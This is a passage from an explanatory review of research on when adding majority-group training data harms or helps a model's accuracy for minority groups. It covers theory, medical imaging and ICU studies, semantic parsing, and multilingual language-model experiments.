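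The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If values are spread evenly between two fixed limits, a hundred examples already come close to both limits, so more examples can barely widen the range. For a range of length 1, the formula gives a shift of less than 0.005 with 100 minority examples, however large the majority becomes. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling offers no reliable advantage for data of this kind.

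In the example above, the majority and the minority are classes, so they have different answers. The app company's groups are regions, and every region has some customers who install an app and some who do not. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat this case separately, again with an irrelevant feature that correlates with the answer. Here, extra majority data tilts the boundary instead of shifting it, so predictions start to depend on the irrelevant feature.

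One can picture each group as a round cloud of points. Within a class, the majority and minority clouds have different centres, and the irrelevant feature determines the distance between them. As the majority's sample grows, its cloud spreads outwards. Once it completely covers the minority's cloud, no minority example lies on the edge of the class. The model then learns the same boundary as it would without the minority's data, even though it classifies every minority training example correctly.

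The proof applies only if the majority's cloud extends further than the minority's by at least the distance between their centres. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, both normally distributed, the majority's cloud extends about 1.39 standard deviations further, so the centres must be no further apart than that. Smaller tilts may occur outside these conditions. Giving an example more weight has no effect here, because it does not move the example to the edge of the cloud.

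Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs. They trained it further on Waterbirds or CelebA, then replaced only its last layer with one trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 91%. The gains were similar when the last layer received only four summary features. The distributions of these features had long tails, as the theory requires.

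The memorisation explanation also predicts that a balanced last layer will help, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that long tails might contribute to subsampling's success.

### What models learn last

Both explanations so far concern the solution that training eventually reaches, while Bachoc and colleagues study how the model changes during training. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. When the majority is large, this is almost the same direction that reduces the majority's loss fastest. So the model first approaches a solution that suits the majority alone, and only then begins to improve for the minority.

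They prove that, under strong imbalance, each solution for the full data has a partner that ignores the minority, and that the two are close together:

distance between the two solutions ≤ 4τ/δ

Here τ limits how much the minority's data can affect the slope and curvature of the average loss, and δ is the smallest curvature of the majority's part of that loss near its own solutions. Doubling the training set with only majority data, as in the app company's purchase, halves the minority's weight in the average, so the bound on the distance also falls by about half.

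When the two solutions are so close, a model can nearly finish training before it makes any progress specific to the minority. The loss also has a very shallow slope near the majority-only solution, so each remaining step is small.

Bachoc and colleagues illustrate the delay with a one-parameter model. Gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's own solution when the minority's relative weight is 1/100, and about 990 when it is 1/10,000. In both cases, it then takes roughly another 460 steps to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the full-data solution. In this example, a larger majority lengthens the phase in which the model learns almost nothing specific to the minority, but barely changes how long the model then takes to catch up.

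Developers usually measure training length in epochs, or complete passes through the training data, instead of steps. Adding majority data increases the number of steps in each epoch, but the model still sees every minority example once per epoch. Training for the same number of epochs therefore offsets at least part of the delay. This offset disappears if the number of steps is fixed instead, because the model then sees each minority example fewer times.

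The rule for when to stop training can also make a model less accurate on the minority. Suppose developers stop once the model gets 98% of the training examples right. If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, the model must get at least a third of the minority examples right to reach that target. If extra majority data cuts the minority's share to 1%, the model can reach the target while getting every minority example wrong.

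In their main test of the delay, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, to tell trucks from cars. They kept all the truck photographs but only enough car photographs to make up about 3% of the data. They trained the network first on trucks alone, then on both classes. Over 30 runs, it needed an average of 469 further epochs to approach the full-data solution. Its parameters changed by a total of only 0.6% of their overall size.

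A truck-only model is a deliberately bad starting point. When training started from ordinary random values, the network reached 99% overall accuracy in about 100 epochs and 99% accuracy on cars in about 140. The car figure is a better guide to the usual delay.

The delay appeared in other data too. In a collection of photographs with ten classes, the researchers cut one class from 5,000 images to 50. ResNet-18 took nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. ResNet-101, the largest network they tried, took about two and a half times as long. Changing the method of gradient descent did not remove the delay, but there was no delay when they kept 80% of the class.

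These image experiments created imbalance by removing minority examples, so they do not show how much a network slows down when the majority grows and the minority stays the same. Two further tests used the imbalance already present in satellite images and income records. The delays were 45% for the satellite images and 416% for the income records, but these tests did not vary the amount of majority data.

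### Does longer training solve the problem?

Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training for imbalanced data, but warn about shortcuts. The warning matters because longer training can improve results on the minority's training examples without improving predictions for new ones. They also tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on income records in which the minority was high-income women. As they added trees, accuracy for these women rose from 55% to 85% on the training data, but only from 53% to 60% on test data before it stopped improving.

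LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show how a shortcut can block later learning. In their problem, the correct answer depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, while a third input matches the answer for every majority example and contradicts it for every minority example. A two-layer network first learns, very quickly, to rely on the third input. It then classifies majority examples so confidently that they produce little loss, and training slows before the network has learned the true rule.

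When the network has enough data that it would learn the rule if the shortcut were absent, its accuracy approaches 100% for the majority and zero for the minority. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

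Longer training therefore helps most when the features a model learns late also apply to new minority examples. If the model is instead memorising exceptions to a shortcut, more training can reduce its training error to zero while its test error stays high.

### How far the results reach

Most of the proofs describe models much simpler than those in use. Sagawa et al. and Chaudhuri et al. prove their results for linear classifiers that separate all the training data. Maity et al. leave the first layer of their network untrained. Bachoc et al. allow more general models but assume that every solution is isolated, whereas large networks usually have regions of equally good solutions. A small penalty on large parameters can make the assumption hold, but Bachoc et al. used no such penalty in their main experiments.

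The experiments use real but fairly small image networks. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-101, which has 42 million parameters, from scratch. The ResNet-50 test by Chaudhuri and colleagues is closer to the common practice of adapting a model already trained on a large dataset.

None of these researchers tested a large language model. Such models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they do not fit all of it. Arguments that assume zero training error therefore do not apply to them directly. Those arguments are more relevant when developers adapt a large model to a small labelled dataset, which it may fit completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis does not depend on memorisation, because it uses new examples at every step, but it covers only a two-layer network on an artificial problem.

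## What happened when researchers added more data and measured each group?

Few studies of groups of people keep the minority's examples fixed and add only majority examples, the way De Silva and colleagues did with rotated photographs. Researchers have more often added a whole new source of data, such as a second hospital, which changes several things at once.

### Adding only photographs of White men

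Tae and Whang's test on photographs of faces from the UTKFace collection is the closest to the app-store example. They trained a small image network to predict each person's race. As they added images of White men only, the harm to most other groups and the benefit to White women both grew.

Their graph ends where the imbalance ratio has risen by about 10. Starting from equal groups, that means about 3,300 images of White men and 300 of each of the other groups. On the graph's scale, no group's loss rose by more than about 0.6. For comparison, the network's average loss was 0.59 when every group had 400 images, equivalent to giving the correct race a probability of about 55%. A rise of 0.6 would cut that probability to about 30%.

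The paper gives the starting point for White men as 50 images in the text and 300 in the graph's caption. In an earlier version, Tae and Whang plotted the whole run from 50 images and then redrew the same data from 300 onwards. White men were the smallest group until they reached 300 images, so adding them up to that point made the data more balanced, and the imbalance ratio fell from 6 to 1. Only the part of the run after 300 images tests the effect of adding majority data.

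Tae and Whang write that the results were similar while the ratio was falling. If other groups' losses were already rising at that point, the added images could do harm even before White men became the majority.

A likely reason is that every added image had the same correct label, "White". The share of images with that label rose from a quarter, when each group had 300 images, to two-thirds, when there were 3,300 images of White men. Predicting "White" more often then lowers the network's average loss but makes it less accurate for Black, Asian and Indian people. White women benefit because the label is correct for them too. Tae and Whang attribute the women's gain to similar data, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of similar faces and a shared label.

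The added images were the only change to the training set, so the experiment isolates them as the cause. But they pushed the model towards one answer more strongly than extra American records would in the app company's case, because those records would include both people who installed an app and people who did not. Tae and Whang mention similar observations on their other datasets but give no figures. One of those datasets would have been closer to the app company's case because it groups census records by race and gender but labels them by income level.

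### A rare request in a growing language system

Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022), in *When More Data Hurts*, also kept the smaller group's examples fixed. They studied systems that turn a user's request into something a computer can act on. Developers keep adding features to these systems, usually by retraining the model on all the old data plus some examples of the new feature. The researchers asked whether a new feature becomes harder to learn as the rest of the dataset grows.

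In one task, the model sorts requests into 68 types, called intents, such as asking about traffic or playing the radio. The researchers tested five intents, one at a time. For each, they kept the number of training examples at 30 while the whole training set grew from 750 requests to 18,000, so the intent's share of the data fell from 4% to about 0.2%. They trained each model three times and averaged the results.

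Overall accuracy rose as the dataset grew, but accuracy on the new intent generally fell. This is a case of harm, though the measure covers only requests that belonged to the new intent. A model that predicts a rare intent less readily will miss more of these requests, but it may also assign fewer other requests to that intent by mistake, which this measure does not count.

In the other, harder task, a calendar assistant had to translate each request into a short program built from 338 kinds of function. The new function had 100 examples, while the training set grew from 5,000 requests to nearly 120,000. Accuracy on the new function often fell as the training set grew, but unevenly, and for some functions it rose at some sizes and fell at others. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the extra data taught the model to write valid programs but also made the new function harder to recognise.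 They saw similar patterns with several other language models and with an older type of network.

### Was the smaller share to blame?

To test whether the new feature suffered only because its share of the data had shrunk, the researchers repeated its examples to restore that share. With 15,000 requests in total, for instance, they copied the 30 examples until there were 600, which kept the share at 4%. This often slowed the decline in accuracy but did not reliably stop it. They also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst-served group instead of the average loss. It raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and accuracy generally still fell as the dataset grew.

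They conclude that imbalance cannot be the only cause. The failure of copying examples is weak evidence for this on its own, since copying an example is equivalent to giving it more weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that extra weight may do little in a network that already fits all its training data.

A further experiment provides stronger evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed that models relied on a few telltale words. In a small dataset, "boss", "manager" and "supervisor" might appear only in requests that use the function for finding someone's manager. A larger dataset also contains requests such as "Add my manager's wife", which need a different function. The researchers measure how reliable the words are as

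signal strength = share of training requests containing a telltale word that use the new function

In their illustration, this falls from 1.0 with 5,000 requests to 0.6 with 100,000, although the number of examples of the new function stays at 100. They call the fall "source signal dilution" and found it for all ten intents and functions they studied.

To test whether dilution caused the harm, the researchers replaced the competing requests with others that lacked the telltale words. The new training sets were as large and as imbalanced as the old ones, except at the largest size. The decline in accuracy often shrank, and for several intents and functions accuracy rose as the dataset grew. The models could therefore handle a new function that made up only one example in a thousand, as long as the added data did not use the same words for something else.

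This fits the earlier condition that groups must need different answers for similar inputs. A model with few examples may treat "Who is my manager?" and "Invite my manager's wife" as similar because they share a word, even though a person can see that they are different requests. Most of the harm then comes from the part of the added data that conflicts with the minority's examples.

In the intent task, however, models trained without the competing requests did worse on test requests of that kind, sometimes by a large margin, so the removal partly moved errors from one set of users' requests to another.

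The study isolates growth in the rest of the data as the cause of the decline. However, its groups were kinds of request, and the "majority" was a mixture of all the other intents or functions. The study therefore does not directly test what happens when one group of people comes to dominate a dataset that contains the same range of answers for everyone.

### Adding X-rays from a second hospital

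Adding a hospital's records changes the equipment, the kinds of patient and the frequency of disease along with the balance between groups. Compton and colleagues studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays, of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They added each collection to each of the others and tested nine diagnostic labels, which gave 108 cases. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of them, the 43% mentioned earlier.

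The falls are surprising because the test images came from both hospitals, so adding the second collection made the training data more like the test data. Compton and colleagues trace most of them to a shortcut that appears only when the collections are combined. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of X-rays were labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a model find pneumonia within either collection, but in the combined data an X-ray from MIMIC is about five times as likely to have the label as one from NIH, so a model can lower its average loss by recognising the hospital.

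The researchers used the internal features of networks trained to detect disease to predict which hospital an image came from. The predictions were almost perfect, even for hospitals the networks had not been trained on. A network trained specifically to identify the hospital picked the right one of four 73% of the time from the central 8 by 8 pixels of the image, compared with 25% for guessing.

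Compton and colleagues then checked whether the models actually used this information. A model that associates MIMIC with pneumonia should become more accurate for MIMIC patients with the disease and NIH patients without it, and less accurate for MIMIC patients without the disease and NIH patients with it. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one that the shortcut would misclassify.

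The harm also depended on the disease. Additional data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, but it often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. For most diseases, results were worse when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one. Adding a hospital with few cases strengthens the shortcut, but it also makes the disease rarer in the whole training set, which can make a model less likely to diagnose it at any hospital.

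To remove the shortcut, the researchers discarded healthy X-rays from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In 45 of the 47 harmful cases, this gave better worst-group accuracy than the full combined data. In 33 of those 45, the balanced data also did better than the original hospital's data alone. This supports their explanation, but discarding healthy X-rays also makes disease more common in the training set, which could also have contributed to the improvement. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had not lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

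The study does not isolate majority data as the cause, because two of the four groups it measures are patients from the added hospital, and those groups gained training examples. It does show how combining two datasets can create a misleading pattern that neither contains, even when no group loses data.

### The same three hospitals helped in one place and hurt in another

*The Data Addition Dilemma* used records from 12 American intensive-care units to predict which patients would die. The models trained on 1,500 patients from one hospital, then on those patients plus patients from three others. To choose the three, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The harder this was, the more similar they judged the hospitals to be.

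At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.329 to 0.050. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 0.583 to 0.833. When the researchers instead added a random mixture of patients from the other hospitals, the gap grew to 0.414.

At hospital 199, the same rule widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448, as described earlier, even though it had chosen the same three hospitals in both places. The added records' effect on equality must therefore depend on the data the model already has and the people it will serve.

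At hospital 199, the AUC, a measure of overall performance, also rose from 0.842 to 0.855. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Developers who checked only the AUC would have considered adding the data a success.

Much of the difference between the two hospitals may be chance, as the researchers suspect for hospital 199, where 96% of patients were White. A test set of 400 there would include about seven Black patients, and one changed prediction in a group that small moves its accuracy by 14 percentage points. The improvement at hospital 443 could also be chance, since three more correct predictions in a group of 12 would raise accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. The added records came from patients of every group, so neither result isolates the effect of adding majority data.

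### A larger test in intensive care

Tan and colleagues studied the same 12 hospitals in more detail. They started with 1,000 patients from each hospital, then added 1,000 from each of the other hospitals in turn and, as a control, 1,000 more from the same hospital. They tested each model on 400 patients. They repeated the work with three types of model, and the main results come from logistic regression.

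Overall results often didn't reflect what happened to smaller groups. At hospital 420, additional data improved accuracy overall and for White patients, but sometimes significantly reduced it for Black patients and those in the "Other" category. This happened even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. At hospital 167, every addition raised the overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients. The reverse sometimes happened in tests with a neural network. At hospitals 199 and 338, adding data greatly improved accuracy for Black patients while overall accuracy barely changed or fell.

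The control roughly doubles every group and keeps the imbalance ratio the same, so a growing majority share cannot explain a fall in accuracy for Black patients. Hospital 420's patients were 86% White, 8% Other and 5% Black. Among 1,000 of them, about 46 would be Black, and a second 1,000 would add about 46 more. The fall could come from the pull towards the majority, which remains when all groups grow together. It could also be due to chance, because a test set of 400 would contain only about 18 Black patients.

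Tan and colleagues found the same unevenness in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston medical centre (separate from the X-ray collection of a similar name). They treated emergency, elective and urgent admissions as three sources and predicted deaths in hospital. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Tested on | Added | Overall | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
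|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | More emergency | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Emergency | Elective | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Urgent | Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |

The paper prints these figures under two sets of column headings that disagree by one column. The table above uses the set under which the groups' changes, weighted by size, add up to the overall change. Under either set, overall accuracy could rise while a smaller group's accuracy fell, even when the added patients came from the same kind of admission. Most of the changes are small, though, and the largest fall is based on very few people. The urgent source had 746 patients, of whom 12 were Asian and 17 were Black.

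All these additions included patients from every group, so they do not isolate the effect of majority data either. Tan and colleagues also ran tests in which they added patients from only one group, to see whether this helped others in the same group. Adding only White patients and measuring the effect on Black patients would have come much closer to the app company's purchase.

### Which additions helped?

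Tan and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a rise in a group's share of the training data and the change in the model's accuracy for that group. Adding more patients from the group did not reliably produce a larger gain either. A hospital trying to serve a small group better therefore may not succeed by choosing a source with a high proportion of patients from that group. But the added patients came from other hospitals, so more minority data from the right hospital could still help.

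The researchers also scored how closely each added group of patients resembled the same group at the test hospital, using the method from *The Data Addition Dilemma*. These scores did not predict changes in accuracy for White or Black patients either. The one exception to all three negative findings was the neural network, for which a higher share, more patients and greater similarity were all associated with better accuracy for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups.

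The measure that did track accuracy was mean discrepancy, which compares how often a model predicts an outcome in a group with how often it occurs there:

mean discrepancy = | share of patients predicted positive − share actually positive |

Suppose 20 of 200 patients in a group die, but the model predicts only 8 deaths. The mean discrepancy is 12/200, or 0.06. At least 12 predictions must be wrong, so the model's accuracy for the group cannot exceed 94%. It may be lower. If two of the eight patients predicted to die survive, the model has missed 14 deaths and raised two false alarms, so its accuracy is 92%. In general,

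accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. When added data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, that group's accuracy tended to rise. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model is less accurate for a group whose outcome rate differs from the overall rate in the training data, because the model's predictions shift towards the overall rate. This resembles the star-rating example, where the shared average moved away from the minority's true average.

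The correlation is partly expected because both measures come from the same predictions for the same patients. If a model's only errors are missed deaths, the mean discrepancy equals the error rate. Where deaths are rare, many errors are likely to be missed deaths. A low discrepancy also does not guarantee good predictions, because ten missed deaths and ten false alarms cancel out.

Tan and colleagues propose choosing the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group developers want to help. To apply this rule as they define it, developers must train a model with each candidate source and test it on patients from that group whose outcomes they know. Developers could then compare the models' accuracy directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining why an added source failed than for predicting which one will succeed.

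### Correcting the predictions afterwards

If a model has a mean discrepancy, such as predicting too few deaths, developers can also try to remedy it by adjusting the model's scores after training. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps each score to a new probability without reversing the order of patients' scores. They fitted it on 200 patients kept out of training, from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data.

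The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group. Each arrow points from the change without the correction to the change with it.

| Group | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 → +3.4 | +0.6 → +1.5 | −4.1 → −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 → +8.7 | +1.2 → +0.1 | −3.4 → −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 → +2.8 | +0.7 → +2.2 | −3.4 → +1.2 |

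Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good source matters more than correcting the scores, and that doing both generally works best. The best source without correction usually beat the worst source with it, but they identified the best and worst sources from the test results. When groups are small, those results are noisy, and some sources will look very good or very bad by chance. A hospital choosing a source in advance should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the paper reports.

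They also write that the combination improves the worst outcomes. Their figures support this only for White patients, whose accuracy improved with the correction in all three columns. The worst outcomes became worse for Black patients and those in the "Other" category. One likely reason is that everyone received the same correction, and most of the 200 patients used to fit it would usually have been White. A correction that minimises average error can favour the majority.

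## When does extra majority data leave smaller groups unharmed, or help them?

Adding majority data often doesn't harm smaller groups, and it can help them. In the star-rating example, American ratings improved predictions for everyone else as long as the two groups' true averages were close enough. Developers rarely know how close two groups' true averages are, so they need something they can measure before collecting more data.

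### Groups that barely respond to their share of the data

Alloula and colleagues tested how much a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy on that group. They used four collections: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. They divided each collection into two groups in several ways, such as by sex or by the angle of the X-ray. They trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on sets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. For each group, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against share. A slope of 0.10 means the model is about ten percentage points more accurate on a group when that group supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none.

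The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them, averaged over the two groups in each division, for models in which fine-tuning adjusted every parameter.

| Task | Division into groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| | White or non-White | −0.003 |
| | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Telling malignant from benign skin lesions | Random | −0.010 |
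| | Sex | 0.058 |
| | Source of the photographs | 0.129 |
| Finding toxic comments | Year of the comment | 0.013 |
| | Whether it mentions race | 0.037 |
| | Whether it mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 |

A random division should have no effect, so its slope of −0.010 gives a rough idea of the noise in the skin results. The X-ray model was about equally accurate for women whether they supplied all the fine-tuning images or none. For skin lesions, the balance of the sexes in the training images mattered much more. Whether balancing a dataset by sex is worthwhile therefore depends on the task and the data.

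Each majority example in these sets replaced a minority example. If the swap makes no difference to the minority, majority and minority examples are about equally useful to it, and adding majority examples without removing any minority ones should help it about as much as adding more minority examples. Alloula and colleagues did not test this, and they leave growing training sets to future work.

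A flat line can also mean that the model had little left to learn. The first round of training used about 33,000 X-rays from every group, so even a model fine-tuned without women had already been trained on many X-rays of women. When the researchers trained models from scratch, a group's share of the training data had about ten times as large an effect on the loss for that group as when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

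Alloula and colleagues also cite two earlier medical-imaging studies, by Weng and colleagues (2023) on chest X-rays and Čevora and colleagues (2025) on outlining abdominal organs. In some tests from these studies, raising the proportion of female images left performance on women unchanged or lowered it.

### Warning signs that worked only sometimes

Alloula and colleagues found that groups did not consistently benefit more from a larger share of the training data when they were rare in the initial data, when the initial model served them badly, or when one answer was much more common than the other among their members. For instance, X-rays that showed support devices made up less than a quarter of the collection, but accuracy on them hardly changed with their share.

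The signs were useful on some datasets. On the X-rays, groups with low initial accuracy tended to gain more from a larger share, with a correlation of 0.52. On the comments, initial accuracy and class imbalance were both strong predictors, with absolute correlations of 0.93 and 0.95, though across only 12 groups. On the skin photographs, all three correlations were close to zero. A developer with a new dataset would not know in advance which of these cases applied.

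### Distance between groups inside the model

Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the last layer uses that list to choose an answer. If the network represents men and women with the same disease similarly, a last layer that works for one group should work for the other. If their representations differ, the network needs training examples from both groups. The researchers call this the latent separation hypothesis.

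In their digit experiment, a network classified red and green digits as odd or even, a task for which colour is irrelevant. The network represented the two colours almost identically, while its representations of digits below five and digits of five or more were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Changing the proportion of red digits had little effect on accuracy for either colour, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share of the data fell. A model can use what it learns from red 7s to classify green 7s, but examples of 2 and 3 don't teach it that 7 is odd.

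The researchers measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers compare groups only among examples with the same correct answer, so a difference in how common a disease is does not count as separation.

Their theorem concerns two classifiers that share a fixed representation and differ only in the last layer. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each answer, then for either group

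| change in group accuracy | ≤ 2ε + | change in overall accuracy |

A group's representations differ from everyone's by at most ε, so any last layer's accuracy for that group is within ε of its overall accuracy. This holds for both classifiers, so the change in the group's accuracy differs from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. If ε = 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, the group's accuracy can change by at most 0.07.

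Alloula and colleagues state the theorem for tasks with two possible answers, where the training sets differ only in group shares and the test population stays the same. The proof does not depend on how the developers trained the last layers, so it also covers adding majority data to an existing training set. If the representation stays fixed, the minority's accuracy after the addition is at most ε below overall accuracy.

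The theorem guarantees that close groups are insensitive to their shares of the training data, but distant groups may be insensitive too. The guarantee is also loose. It allowed changes of up to 0.25 for most groups and more than 0.5 for the skin photographs, whereas no slope on the three real-world collections exceeded 0.02 when the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer, as the theorem assumes.

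ε is also hard to measure. The researchers estimated the distance for each number in the representation and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers. Small samples inflate the estimate, so even a random division of the skin photographs scored above 0.25.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the theorem is. When the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.33 is weak support, since each real-world dataset had only 5 to 11 divisions to compare.

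They also tried to reduce separation directly by adding a penalty for it during the initial training on X-rays. Separation fell by 13%, and the average accuracy slope for five divisions fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have made the model less responsive to useful information in general.

### Deciding which groups to balance

A developer can measure separation in an existing model before buying any data. This requires a sample with known groups and correct answers but no further training, whereas fitting curves like those Rolf and colleagues use requires training many models.

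Alloula and colleagues tried this with two large radiology models, each already trained on over a million images. Both models separated types of image, such as frontal and side views, more than they separated age groups, ethnic groups or sexes. The researchers predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by type of image would matter most. Doing so raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

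They suggest that developers balance the divisions with high separation and otherwise spend their budget on the quality and total amount of data. They also warn against using a low score as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. A model may be insensitive to the proportions of White and non-White patients but still sensitive to differences among the groups that "non-White" lumps together.

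### English text in multilingual language models

The clearest test of adding majority data on top of the existing data comes from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each language is a group, and English is usually the majority. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) asked whether more English makes a model worse at other languages. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages.

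The experiments varied the share of English in two ways. One series of models always trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so more English meant less of the other text. The other series always trained on 90 billion tokens of other languages, plus a varying amount of English. These are the approximate amounts, in billions of tokens.

| English share | Fixed total: English | Fixed total: other languages | English added: English | English added: other languages |
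|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 135 | 90 |

When the total amount of text was fixed, average loss on the other languages stayed fairly steady until English made up about 40% of the text, then rose. When English was added on top of the other languages' text, their average loss barely changed, even when English reached 60%. Models of both sizes showed the same pattern.

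Like other replacement studies, the fixed-total series mixes the effect of adding English with the effect of removing text in other languages. Comparing the two series in the bottom row of the table shows that the removal caused the harm. English makes up 60% of the text in both, so the other languages have the same weight in the average loss. Their loss rose in the fixed-total series, where their text was cut by more than half, but not in the other series, which contained over twice as much English.

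The added English data improved performance in English but did not visibly change performance in the other languages, so it widened the gap without harming them. If a developer could have spent the same money on text in other languages, those languages may have missed out on an improvement.

The finding of no visible harm is an average over 29 languages. Haitian Creole, the smallest, supplied only about 0.7 billion of the 90 billion non-English tokens, so its loss could rise without moving the average much. The tests also stop at 60% English, which leaves 40% for other languages, whereas Meta's Llama 3 had only 8% non-English text in its training data. The extra English also came with extra training, so the result does not apply to a developer with a fixed amount of computing.

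### What happened when researchers removed English text

A more recent experiment on a larger model runs in the opposite direction. In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) trained a 10.6-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens in eight languages. English made up 63.2% of the text and Swahili, the smallest, 0.85%. In one run, they cut English to 44.5% and kept all the text in the other seven languages.

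Removing more than half of the English data raised the smaller languages' average loss by 2.0%. Loss rose in every one of them, by 1.0% in Khmer to 2.6% in Swahili, but it should have fallen if English had been crowding them out. English loss rose by 6.6%.

The cut also left the model with 33.7% fewer training tokens, so the parameters that all languages share received less training. Performance in the smaller languages may have fallen because a model learns things from English text that are useful in Swahili, or because the model trained for less time. Training both models for the same number of steps, with some text repeated in the smaller mixture, would help separate these explanations. The distinction matters less for a developer who would discard English text without replacing it, since both effects would follow. Tarun and colleagues draw no conclusion about how efficient English text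 is.

### Languages that do better alone

Other experiments show that a language can lose from sharing a model. In Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, the comparison is between a model trained on one language and a model trained on equal amounts of that language and a partner. The first model trains on M tokens, here 42 billion. If the bilingual model needs B tokens in total to reach the same loss, then

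transfer score = (2M − B) / M

A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the language of interest, to match a monolingual model trained on 42 billion, so the partner language's text neither helped nor hurt. At a score of 1, the partner's text was as useful as text in the language of interest. At −0.5, the bilingual model needed 105 billion tokens, 52.5 billion of them in the language of interest.

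English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. But Urdu and Pashto, which have relatively little text online, had clearly negative scores with every partner. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

*MGhana-ST* (2026) found large losses with much less data. It compared speech translation systems each trained on one Ghanaian language or dialect with a single system trained on four together. It measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Joint training cut the score for Ewe from 15.5 to 8.5 and for Fante from 47.6 to 42.5, and left Ga and Twi about the same. Fante had the least training data, at 1.6 hours compared with 6.2 for Twi. Ewe was unrelated to most of the other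 data and came from a different collection of recordings.

These losses are compatible with the finding that adding English did no harm, because the studies used different baselines. Foroutan and colleagues added English to models that already had to handle 29 other languages. Longpre and colleagues and *MGhana-ST* compared shared models with a model devoted to one language. Urdu could do better in its own model than in a shared one, and still lose nothing more when developers add English to the shared model.

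### What the harmless cases have in common

Where extra majority data did no harm, the smaller languages had enough text of their own. In the fixed-total series from Foroutan and colleagues, performance in the other languages stayed steady when they had at least 60 billion tokens combined and fell only when they had fewer.

Tarun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four languages. Training on the Urdu and Swahili text twice instead of once lowered loss by 5.3% for Urdu and 5.7% for Swahili, and raised it by only 0.3% for English and Korean. Repeating examples helped much less with the rare requests that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that a language model still has plenty to learn from a text after one pass.

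In the star-rating example, by contrast, a group with plenty of its own data was more easily harmed, but that model had to give everyone the same answer. A language model can usually tell Urdu from English, so it can learn different patterns for each if it has enough text in both and enough capacity to store what it learns.

Room depends mainly on the size of the model. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to models trained on equal amounts of text in up to 50 languages:

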